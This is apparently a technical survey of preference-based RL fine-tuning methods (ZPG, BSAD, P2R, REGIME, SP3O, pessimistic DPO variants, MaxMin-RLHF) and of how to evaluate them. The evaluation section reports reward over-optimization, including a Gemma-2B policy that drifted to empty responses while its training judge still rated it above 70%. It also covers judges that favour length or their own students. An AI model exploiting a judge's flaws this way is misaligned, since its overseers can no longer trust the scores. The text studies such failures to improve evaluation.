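1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and form a perturbed policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
2. Run both policies N times and pair up the trajectories.
3. Show each pair to M judges, and let p_n be the share who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory in pair n. Move shares very close to 0 or 1 inwards to a fixed limit.
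4. Convert each share into a reward difference with the inverse link function σ⁻¹, which under Bradley-Terry is log(p/(1−p)), and average over pairs.
5. Estimate the gradient as ĝ = (d/μ) · (average difference) · v, and change θ by αĝ, where α is the learning rate.

Dividing by μ turns the difference into a slope along v. The factor d is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the squared gradient.

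Suppose a policy has two parameters, the perturbation size is μ = 0.1, the perturbation direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the step size is α = 0.05. For each of four pairs, 100 judges vote, and the perturbed policy gets 60%, 45%, 55% and 52% of the votes. The log-odds of these shares give estimated reward differences of 0.41, −0.20, 0.20 and 0.08, which average 0.121. The gradient estimate is 20 × 0.121 × v = (1.46, 1.94), so the parameters move by (0.073, 0.097). A negative average would have moved them in the opposite direction.

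Those 400 labels are barely enough. With 100 judges, the sampling error in one reward difference is about 0.2, and averaging four pairs reduces it to 0.1. The step could easily have gone in the wrong direction, even without the added randomness of the trajectories.

ZPG avoids DPO's error by converting shares into rewards before averaging over luck. In the tool example, the pairs give reward differences of 9 and −1, which average to the correct value, 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. The conversion requires a panel of judges for each pair. A single judge gives a share of 0 or 1, which step 3 moves to, say, 0.001 or 0.999. The differences are then ±6.9 and average −1.2, so the policy moves away from the tool however many pairs it collects. With 1,000 judges per pair and the same limits, the average is about +0.6, which is too small but has the right sign.

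The conversion also requires judges who are inconsistent in a known way. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined if the link function is unknown, even when there are only two candidates for it. It proves the same for judges who always pick the trajectory with the higher reward. Such a judge prefers the tool attempt 20% of the time whether success is worth 10 or 1.1. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) extends preference-based learning to an unknown link function, so by the first result it must make some other assumption instead.

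### How many comparisons a step needs

Let H be the number of actions in a trajectory, with total reward between 0 and H. Zhang and Ying prove that after T steps the squared length of the gradient, at a randomly chosen step, is on average at most of order

Hd/T + d²·√(log M / M) + H·d^1.5/√N.

The three terms come from the limited number of steps, judges per pair and trajectories per step. Bringing their sum down to ε takes about Hd/ε steps, each with H²d³/ε² pairs and d⁴/ε² judges per pair. One step therefore needs about H²d⁷/ε⁴ comparisons, and the whole run H³d⁸/ε⁵, up to a logarithmic factor. Even then, the policy is only guaranteed to be near a point where the slope is zero, which could be a poor local optimum.

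The experiment with ZPG used a five-by-five grid with rewards and penalties on some squares. The agent makes 20 moves, and each move goes in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. The policy has 100 parameters, so at ε = 1 the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ comparisons per step. The experiment used a million per step, from 1,000 simulated judges on 1,000 pairs, and ran for 1,000 steps. The bound is evidently very pessimistic, but the experiment still used a billion comparisons in total.

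| Method | Average return, Bradley-Terry judges | Average return, judges with a different link function |
|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| ZBCPG, which perturbs a few parameters at a time | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| DPO with a fixed reference policy | −4.13 | −4.25 |

Each figure's margin of 0.09 covers only the evaluation of the final policy, not variation between training runs. ZPG's lead over the reward model is therefore uncertain in the first column and clearer in the second, where the reward model used the wrong link function. DPO's very poor result can't be due mainly to the environment's randomness, because online DPO ran in the same environment. Both versions collected new trajectories throughout these runs, but DPO penalized distance from the initial policy, which was random, while online DPO penalized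 distance from the current one.

Perturbing every parameter of a language model looks infeasible with human labels. For a small adapter with a million trainable parameters, a gradient of length 1 and μ = 0.1, a perturbation in a random direction typically changes the expected reward by about 0.1/√1,000,000 = 0.0001, which moves a 50% win rate to 50.0025%. Telling whether that one perturbation helped would take about 1.6 billion labels. Training can make progress with less certainty about each step, but ZPG also discards its labels after each update because they compare two policies that it won't use again.

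Zeroth-order training uses less memory because it needs no backpropagation. *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models, but keeps a reward model, which it updates after every iteration. Scoring with a reward model takes little compute, so the number of evaluations matters less. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the method to networks of agents that each estimate their own gradient from comparisons.

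### Finding good actions by duels between batches

When there are few states and actions, a learner can find the best action in each state directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) proposes an algorithm for this, BSAD, which works backwards from the last decision. For each state at that step, it holds duels between actions until one provably beats all the others. It then moves to the step before and tries each action there, following the actions it has already chosen for the rest of the attempt. To reach all the states that need duels, it explores the earlier steps with a bonus for rarely visited states. This exploration needs no preference labels.

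In each duel, the agent runs M attempts with each of two actions, and a judge says which batch has the higher average reward. In the tool example, a judge who always picks the better attempt prefers the tool only 20% of the time when M = 1. With M = 4, one success is enough to lift the tool's average above 1, so the tool wins 59% of duels, and with M = 9 it wins 87%. The best action provably wins more than half its duels once M is large enough, so BSAD, unlike ZPG, doesn't need inconsistent judges. However, to give one label at M = 9, the judge has to review 18 attempts and compare the two averages.

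The bound on the number of attempts is *instance-dependent*, which means that it is smaller for easier problems. With S states, A actions and a failure probability of δ, it is of order

H³·S·A³·M·log(1/δ) / (gap · reach)².

The gap is how far the best action's win rate exceeds ½ in the closest duel, and the reach is the highest achievable probability of visiting the hardest-to-reach state. Larger batches require more data per duel but widen the gap. For the tool, raising the batch size M from 4 to 9 reduces M/gap² from 490 to 67. In the BSAD paper's simulation, where a reward of 10 came one time in ten, batches of 2 and 4 led BSAD to the wrong action, while large batches let it learn almost as fast as an algorithm that observed the rewards.

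That problem had two decisions and a few states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, A³ alone is 10¹⁵, so BSAD can't train a language model token by token. But developers can still use batched comparisons when an agent is choosing among a few options, by running each option several times and having the judge compare the sets of results two at a time.

### Reductions to ordinary reinforcement learning

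Wang and colleagues keep the reward function and study how much harder learning becomes when only comparisons are available. Their interface, P2R, sits between the judges and any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in the reward. It stores the set of reward functions consistent with the labels so far and a fixed baseline trajectory. When the algorithm needs a trajectory's reward, P2R checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree on the difference between that reward and the baseline's. If they do, P2R returns that difference without requesting new comparisons. Otherwise, judges compare the trajectory with the baseline many times, and P2R uses the link function to convert the win rate into a reward difference, then removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

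The number of attempts is the same as with observed rewards, and the number of labels depends on how complex the reward is, not on how long training lasts. If judges compare single actions in a small problem, coming within ε of the best policy takes about H³SA/ε² attempts and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) labels, where α is now the smallest slope of the link function. For a grid with 25 states, 4 actions and 20 moves, that is 800,000/ε² attempts and 4,000,000/(α²ε²) labels. ZPG doesn't offer this guarantee of near-optimal reward.

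The fixed baseline comes from a random policy, and comparisons against such a weak opponent give uninformative labels. When judges compare whole trajectories, 1/α² can grow exponentially with the total reward.

For preferences that fit no reward, Wang and colleagues aim for the minimax winner. If the comparison depends only on the final state, two copies of a no-regret learner can find the minimax winner by playing each other. They point out that when a reward exists and the environment is deterministic, the minimax winner also maximizes reward. In a random environment, it may not. Judges prefer the tool attempt 42% of the time, so the minimax winner always answers from memory, although the tool earns twice as much on average. A developer who trains an agent by self-play on single attempts therefore favors frequent small wins over rare large ones.

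### Exploring first and asking for labels afterwards

P2R needs judges to be available throughout training. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) separates exploration from labeling. Its algorithm, REGIME, assumes that the reward is linear in d known features of each state and action. It first learns how the environment behaves, without any labels. Then it repeatedly picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs didn't cover, and runs each policy once. Judges label the resulting pairs of trajectories only after all of them have been collected, in parallel if needed. REGIME then fits a reward to the labels and computes the best policy for it.

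REGIME needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² labels, leaving out factors for the number of steps and the size of the features. κ grows exponentially with the largest total reward, but the number of labels doesn't depend on the number of states. An earlier method needed an additional S²Ad/ε² labels. With 1,000 states (S), 10 actions (A) and 10 features (d), REGIME saves 100 million/ε² labels, though it still needs that many attempts in the environment. The trajectories can also be reused with new labels if the developer later wants a different behaviour. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) also explores first and then asks about the region it has explored.

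To reduce κ, Zhan and colleagues also analyse judges who compare two actions in the same state. κ is then exponential in how much a single action can change the total reward, which is often far less than the total reward itself. But these judges must know how well each action would turn out if the agent played perfectly from then on. For open-ended language tasks, the harder requirement is probably exploring without a reward, because most of the text an agent could explore is worthless.

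### Comparing short segments

Zhang and Ying returned to the problem in August 2026 with *SP3O* (Assmus et al., 2026), a method that uses gradients. Judges compare trajectory segments, which may start from different states. As in ZPG, several judges see each pair, and the inverse link function turns their votes into a reward difference. The update then raises the probability of the actions in the better segment, with corrections for how much the policy has changed since it produced them. The policy's gradient gives the effect of every parameter on those actions, so SP3O doesn't have to search in random directions. It can also make several updates with one set of labels.

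They prove that comparing segments gives the right gradient, up to a constant factor, if the policy hasn't yet changed and judges account for how promising each segment's ending is. Judges will make some errors in assessing these endings, but longer segments reduce their effect. If future rewards lose 1% of their value per step, 96% of the error remains with 5-step segments and 61% with 50-step segments. However, judges must view ten times as many steps with the longer segments for the same sampling error. In a simulated running task, the best segment length rose with the labelling budget, as expected from this trade-off.

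On three simulated robots, at least one version of SP3O beat ZPG, online DPO and an earlier gradient method, P3O, at the longest time horizon. ZPG got worse on all three as the horizon grew. The comparison favours SP3O in one respect, because its simulated judge had access to the rewards that actually followed each segment, which a person watching only the segment would not have.

Assmus and colleagues also trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity score to compare single sentences. SP3O did better than online DPO and about as well as P3O on continuations of 64 tokens. With longer continuations, SP3O learned faster, while the other two slowed down. They left ZPG out of this test. They acknowledge that SP3O needs judgments throughout training, which limits it to tasks where feedback is easy to get. Neither test measures how well SP3O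 performs in a random environment, because the GPT-J task has no tools or users whose responses vary, and the simulated robots always respond the same way to the same action in the same state.

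## Planning for the worst-case reward or the worst-served group

The online methods described so far need a judge throughout training. A developer with only a fixed dataset can't get judgments of responses missing from it, and has to make assumptions about them. Optimism assumes the best about these responses, while *pessimism* assumes the worst, as if an opponent chose the reward after seeing the policy. The terms "minimax" and "max-min" describe this problem, but also the preference game and the problem of protecting the group of users that a policy serves worst.

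In the table, J(r, π) is the KL-penalized objective when the true reward is r, and r ranges over the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well. The reward of group u is r_u.

| Formulation | Objective | Chosen to maximize | Chosen to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | max over π, max over r: J(r, π) | policy and reward | – |
| Pessimism | max over π, min over r: J(r, π) | policy | reward |
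| Group max-min | max over π, min over u: E[r_u] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) | policy | group |
| Preference game | max over π, min over π′: P(π beats π′) | policy | opposing policy |

### Two signs, two policies

In the three-response example from the first section, with β = 0.5, suppose the data show that B is worth 1 more than A but include no comparisons with C. Relative to A, C could be worth anything from −2 to 2. The last two columns give each policy's reward minus its KL penalty.

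| Policy | A | B | C | Value if C is worth 2 | Value if C is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Optimistic | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.06 | −1.58 |
| Pessimistic | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.0006 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Pessimistic about the gain over the reference | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The optimistic policy mostly gives C, and the pessimistic policy almost never does. The last row is also pessimistic, but about the improvement over the reference policy. The reference policy gives C a tenth of the time. If the new policy does the same, C's reward affects both equally, which guarantees an improvement of 0.21 whatever C is worth. The worst case therefore depends on the baseline.

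### Why a supervised loss is pessimistic

VPO, the method of Cen and colleagues, becomes pessimistic when the sign of its extra term is reversed. It then minimizes ℓ(r) + α·J⋆(r), which favours reward functions under which even the best policy achieves little. Since J⋆(r) is the maximum of J(r, π) over policies, this is

min over r, max over π: ℓ(r) + α·J(r, π).

If rewards are linear in known features, this expression is convex in r and strongly concave in π, so the order of the two steps doesn't matter. Dividing by α gives

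max over π, min over r: J(r, π) + ℓ(r)/α.

The imaginary opponent picks the reward function that is worst for the policy, but incurs a penalty for contradicting the data. A larger α reduces this penalty and makes the learner more cautious.

Substituting the implicit reward, as in the optimistic case, turns the objective into

L(π) = L_DPO(π) − αβ · E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the baseline policy.

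The new term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, independently derived the same loss and named the method RPO. Others had already added a supervised loss to DPO because DPO often lowers the probability of the responses that judges chose. The derivation gives a reason for adding it, which is that the supervised loss has the same effect as an adversary who picks the reward.

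Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses in the dataset as the baseline. In the example, these are all A or B, so raising their probability pushes the probability of C towards zero. Using the reference policy instead would keep it at 0.10, as in the last row of the table. But their theorem requires the data to cover the baseline, which rules out the reference policy here because it sometimes gives C.

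The theorem guarantees that, after N comparisons, the learned policy's reward is lower than that of any well-covered policy by at most the order of exp(2R)·C²/√N, where R is the range of the rewards and C measures how well the data cover the policy being compared against. The data don't need to cover bad responses. The bound has the same exponential dependence on the reward range as XPO's. The theorem also requires the reward class to satisfy a convexity condition that neural networks generally don't.

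In experiments with two models of about 7 billion parameters, the supervised term kept the probability of chosen responses well above its level under plain DPO, but the gains in quality were less clear. GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, but with only 150 prompts each, neither figure is clearly different from 50%. On AlpacaEval 2, RPO scored 23.3 to DPO's 21.2 for the first model and 15.5 to 15.4 for the second.

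Cen and colleagues tested pessimistic VPO on multiple-choice science questions. It performed consistently well with three language models and avoided the decline they call over-optimization. However, their training pairs set the correct answer against each wrong one, so every answer option appeared in training. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the extra term's ability to stabilize training than for its ability to handle unfamiliar responses.

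### Whether more labels are coming

Pessimism makes sense when the developer can't buy more labels, because nothing will correct a wrong guess. If the developer deploys the optimistic policy in the example and C turns out to be bad, that policy's value is 2.10 lower than the pessimistic policy's for as long as it stays in use.

With online collection, the optimistic policy soon produces enough data to tell whether C is good or bad. C beats B 73% of the time if it is worth 2 and 5% of the time if it is worth −2, so five comparisons are enough to tell which is true with about 98% confidence. If both responses come from the optimistic policy, collecting five pairs of C with another response takes about 11 rounds, and the total loss is about 23 if C is bad. The pessimistic policy gives C about once in 1,500 responses, so it collects almost no data on C. If C is good, the pessimistic policy loses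 0.54 per round, and after about 45 rounds its total loss is larger than the optimistic policy's loss of 23.

A developer can also explore during training and then fit the final policy pessimistically to all the data. Liu and colleagues suggest combining their loss with exploratory data collection but leave this to future work. For preference games, ENPO already has a similar split between its explorer and its likelihood term.

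### Pessimism without knowing who wrote the data

*Over-optimization* occurs when a policy improves on its training objective while its answers get worse, often because it exploits errors in the learned reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this and adds a chi-squared penalty in a method called χ²PO. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 tries, its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 6.9, but its chi-squared divergence is 999.

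According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), the guarantees for both χ²PO and DPO with a supervised loss require knowing the policy that generated the data, or a baseline that the data cover well. Developers often know neither. Many language models wrote the responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, including proprietary ones whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute.

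Their method, PEPO, gets its pessimism from an ensemble of policies:

1. Split the comparisons into L separate parts.
2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly more conservative DPO loss. Each policy is a small adapter on a shared language model.
3. Give each response a weight equal to the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, after a correction that puts the members on a common scale.
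4. Sample responses in proportion to these weights.

Suppose one member gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Ignoring the correction, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the final probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. C ends up with only 0.17 even though one member gave it 0.5. To sample from this policy, the system draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to its weight divided by that member's probability. It accepts 60% of draws in this example and fewer when the members disagree more, so generation is slower on uncertain prompts.

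The number of comparisons PEPO needs grows as the data's coverage of the target policy worsens, but the data need not cover every other policy. However, the theorem treats each response as a separate entry in a table, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, so the theorem gives no useful figure for free text. The theorem also requires 19 ensemble members for a single prompt with three responses and a 5% chance of failure, whereas the experiments worked best with two or three members because adding more left each with too little data.

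The experiments used a faster version that approximates the rule token by token. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 at each method's best epoch.

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

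The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so PEPO's leads over χ²PO are probably real. But PEPO must run all its members to generate an answer, and it doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further.

### When the KL penalty is enough

The KL penalty already discourages large departures from the reference policy, so a separate penalty for uncertainty may seem unnecessary. For learning a single reward from fixed data, it can still make a large difference. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse an algorithm that lowers each response's estimated reward by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the response appears in the data. For one prompt with K possible responses and n samples, its shortfall is at most of order

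K·C/(β·n), or √(K·C/n) when β is small,

where C is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any response's probability over the reference policy. They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The known bound for a greedy learner contains exp(1/β) instead of C.

The factor C can be as large as exp(1/β), but it is often far smaller. If the best of three responses has a reference probability of 0.1, C is at most 10, while exp(1/β) is already 22,000 at β = 0.1. The faster 1/n rate begins after about 3,000 samples at β = 0.1 and 300,000 at β = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. (These samples are noisy numerical scores, not comparisons.)

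*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a learner needs neither pessimism nor a coverage condition if the penalty is strongly convex, as the chi-squared divergence is, and extends the result to comparisons. The KL penalty with its arguments reversed, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is not strongly convex in this sense. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses pessimism to get a fast rate for that penalty when the data cover only the optimal policy.

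In preference games, explicit pessimism turns out to be unnecessary. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, fit a preference function to the data by least squares and solve the KL-penalized game as if the fit were exact. With N candidate functions, the duality gap is at most of order

(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni · log(N) / n,

compared with 1/√n for the earlier pessimistic method of Ye and colleagues. C_uni measures how well the data cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent.

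The proof uses two properties of the game. First, the KL penalty makes losses depend on squared errors, as it does for greedy sampling. Second, because one player's gain is the other's loss, errors cancel out on pairs where both players depart from equilibrium. Only errors on pairs with at least one equilibrium response remain, and the coverage condition limits those.

This doesn't contradict the result for a single reward, where pessimism helps because the data then need to cover only the best policy. In a game, the data must cover every opponent of the equilibrium policy, with or without pessimism. In the cyclic example, neither approach could make up for a missing comparison between B and C.

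The fast rate may also improve on 1/√n only when n is very large. With C_uni and the logarithm set to 1 and constants ignored, the new bound is smaller only after about a million comparisons at β = 0.1 and a trillion at β = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues also show that after T rounds of self-play on the fitted preferences, the last policy has the same guarantee, plus an error of order 1/(β√T).

A developer can't check C_uni in advance, because it depends on the unknown equilibrium. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) replaces it with a condition on the reference policy, which the developer knows. The paper proves the 1/n rate for games with m players whose interests needn't be opposed, but the bound now contains exp(m/β), which is about 485 million for two players at β = 0.1.

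### Protecting the worst-served group

Pessimism protects against errors in estimating a single reward. Group max-min is for cases where several rewards are correct because groups of people want different things. A single reward model averages these rewards. If 70% of judges prefer A to B with probability 0.88 and the rest do so with probability 0.12, the model learns a probability of 0.65, which describes neither group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how much a group loses when training uses one reward. The bound rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

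Their algorithm first has to find the groups:

1. Start with one reward model per group, for a chosen number of groups.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives their choices the highest probability.
3. Refit each reward model to its annotators' comparisons, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy.
5. Take a reinforcement-learning step, with the usual KL penalty, to raise the lowest of these averages. Repeat from step 4.

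In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger tests used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups. The grouping step sorted all users correctly after four rounds. A single reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy when the groups were the same size. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for that group and 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than guessing. The next table gives win rates against the original Tulu2-7B for three pairs of groups, judged by each group's preferences.

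| Method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups equal in size | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The second group does 10 to 15 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under the single reward learned from lopsided data. But MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from equally large groups, so the middle row is a fairer comparison. Against that row, its advantage for the second group is 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. With only 50 test prompts, the two smaller differences could easily be due to chance. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that combining several reward models with reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation.

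### How the answer differs from the minimax winner

Suppose 70% of users are in group 1 and 30% in group 2. A suits one group, B suits the other, and C is a compromise.

| Response | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B 65% of the time and C 55% of the time. The minimax winner therefore always gives A, and group 2 gets a reward of 0. Without a KL penalty, group max-min always gives C, so both groups get 1.2. The average reward over all users falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

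If group 1's share falls below about 59%, C beats A and becomes the minimax winner. Group max-min selects C whatever the shares, even if group 2 is 1% of users. This protects small minorities, but a few careless or malicious annotators would have the same influence if the algorithm mistook them for a group.

Group max-min also needs information that comparisons don't provide. Adding 1 to all of group 2's rewards changes none of its choices, but it changes the max-min policy, which then chooses A and C half the time each. To decide which group is worst off, a developer has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, for instance by measuring each group's improvement over the reference policy. The minimax winner avoids this problem because it depends only on win rates.

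In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise between the average and the worst case. They keep the preference game but replace the average win rate with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight, with the amount set by a parameter. The outcomes can vary over annotator groups, prompts or the opponent's responses. They focus on the opponent's responses and prove that self-play with a single policy still finds the equilibrium. In their experiments, safety win rates improved with no statistically significant drop in the ordinary preference win rate.

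## Testing whether exploration helped and whether a reward model is worth its cost

Published gains from exploration range from a percentage point or two of win rate to a projected thousandfold reduction in labels. These figures depend on the baseline, the judge and what counts as a label. A developer should check all three before committing to extra sampling or a second network.

### Counting labels and plotting them

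A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of judgments, including those used for tuning. Asghari and colleagues saved their offline policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. Training on 200,000 labels produced about 20 versions, so choosing one took about 20,000 judgments. The simulated judge supplied these for free, but with human raters they would cost as much as all the labels in the 20,000-label training run that matched the offline policy.

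Win rates are easiest to compare when plotted against the number of labels on a logarithmic axis, because if one method always needs half as many labels as another, its curve lies a constant distance to the left. How many more labels a policy needs to gain two percentage points depends on its starting win rate and on how fast its losses shrink. Suppose the share of comparisons it loses shrinks like n^(−0.1), where n is the number of labels. Going from a 70% win rate to 72% then takes twice as many labels, and going from 90% to 92% takes nine times as many. If losses shrink like n^(−0.3), going from 70% to 72% takes only 26% more.

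Comparing methods at a single budget can also favor one that happens to do well at that budget. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead uses the area under the learning curve, which measures how quickly a reward model's predictions improve. Choosing comparisons actively beat choosing them at random for deep ensembles and two other ways of estimating uncertainty, but not for dropout, and it only matched random choice for the paper's own method. The area gives a lot of weight to early progress, so the final result should be reported with it.

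### Baselines and seeds

An exploring method should be compared with both offline training and passive online training. If offline training needs 200,000 labels, passive online training 50,000 and the exploring method 20,000, then fresh data accounts for a fourfold reduction and exploration for a further 2.5-fold, which together make the tenfold total. The passive run should match the exploring run in everything except exploration. Asghari and colleagues did this well. Their passive online run also sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, but it showed the judge two chosen at random.

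Repeated runs matter because most reported gains are small. Suppose win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the experiments in earlier sections. With one run per method, a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be noise. Three runs per method lower that threshold to about 2.4 points, and 18 lower it to 1 point.

Averages can hide what happened in individual runs. When Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on randomly chosen pairs with a weak reward model as judge, the win rate averaged 73.7% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs at 96% and one at 29% would give those figures. Active selection averaged 96.5% with almost no variation, so it probably prevented a collapse and did little for an ordinary run. Listing the win rate of every run would show whether this is what happened.

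### What the judge can get wrong

The judge that labels the training pairs should not also be used to evaluate whether training worked. Oh and colleagues give an example in which they trained Gemma-2B with a safety reward model as the judge and checked 16 responses during training.

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win rate, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
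| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | not reported |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | not reported |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

Reading a few dozen responses would have caught this, as would a standard test of general ability.

A different judge can still be too close to the first. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of student models on data from two different language models, then had both language models judge the students. Their score measures by what percentage each judge rates its own student above the two judges' average rating for that student. For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the score was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the judges' own answers and 5.2% after DPO, where the judges only labelled pairs. For a student with an average win rate of 50%, a score of 5.2% means the two judges differ by about 5 points, which is more than most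 exploration terms add.

Both policies in a test of exploration normally learn from the same judge, so much of this bias cancels. It doesn't cancel if one method is better at finding the judge's quirks, as an exploring method may well be. The score after supervised fine-tuning was still 8.9% when each judge was a different model from the same series as the model that wrote the training answers, so a judge from another developer is safer.

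Automated judges often favor longer responses. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the Bradley-Terry score of the longer response. A policy whose answers are always longer, but no better, then wins 55% of the time. Exploration terms could lengthen answers by accident, because longer responses have lower log-probabilities. A developer can use length-controlled win rates and also recompute the win rate on only the pairs with similar lengths.

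A Bradley-Terry simulator of raters matches the learner's own assumptions, as in the DeepMind study, and also makes every label independent. But if one person labels a batch of 64 pairs, that person's preference for, say, brief answers affects all 64 labels. The batch then provides less information about raters in general than 64 simulated labels would, and an ensemble that treats the labels as independent becomes too confident. A tougher simulation would use several groups of raters with different rewards, give each batch to a single rater and make a few answers random. If the advantage of exploration disappears under those conditions, it may not hold with real raters either.

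### Weighing extra samples against labels saved

Suppose passive online training samples two responses per label, while an exploring method samples 32 per label but needs half as many labels. The DeepMind method samples 32 if we count its responses to prompts it never sends to the judge. The prices below are illustrative, and each sampled response costs 0.1 cents.

| | Passive online | Exploring |
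|---|---|---|
| Labels | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Sampled responses | 80,000 | 640,000 |
| Cost of sampling | $80 | $640 |
| Total with human labels at $1 each | $40,080 | $20,640 |
| Total with automated labels at 0.2 cents each | $160 | $680 |

With human labels, exploration halves the bill. With automated labels, it makes the bill four times as large.

More generally, let a label cost c times as much as a sampled response, and let exploration reduce the number of labels by a factor of k. Exploration is then cheaper when

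c·(k − 1) > 32 − 2k.

At c = 1,000, as with the human labels here, saving 3% of the labels is enough. At c = 2, exploration has to cut the number of labels by a factor of 8.5. The formula leaves out the cost of training and scoring, as well as the engineers' time, which could easily be the largest cost in a small project.

Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds per round of labelling and updating with their selection rule, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. If each round collects 64 labels, as their batch size suggests, 10,000 labels take 7.9 hours instead of 23 minutes. At $3 per GPU-hour, the difference is about $22, or the price of 22 human labels. The bigger problem is that the rule gave no consistent improvement.

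### Why a separate reward model can help

A reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, so it can't contain any extra information about what people prefer, and it's not obvious why it should help. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that training with a reward model and training with DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

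Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models to summarize, using DPO in every run. The offline version learned from human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those same comparisons, sampled 25 new summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, without collecting new human judgments. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher over three seeds and several dataset sizes.

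Two studies from 2024 offered explanations for such gaps. Tang and colleagues concluded that feedback on the policy's own samples is valuable in itself. Song and colleagues proved that offline methods need better data coverage because these methods control the distance from the reference policy less well. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes, but the gap remained even though their two versions used the same penalty. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimization easier.

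They instead favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this account, training finds a simple reward function from limited data, and the second stage only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies. This predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, so they tested two such tasks. Online training added about 1 point with two-word summaries, and nothing with a reward that counted words shared with a reference summary.

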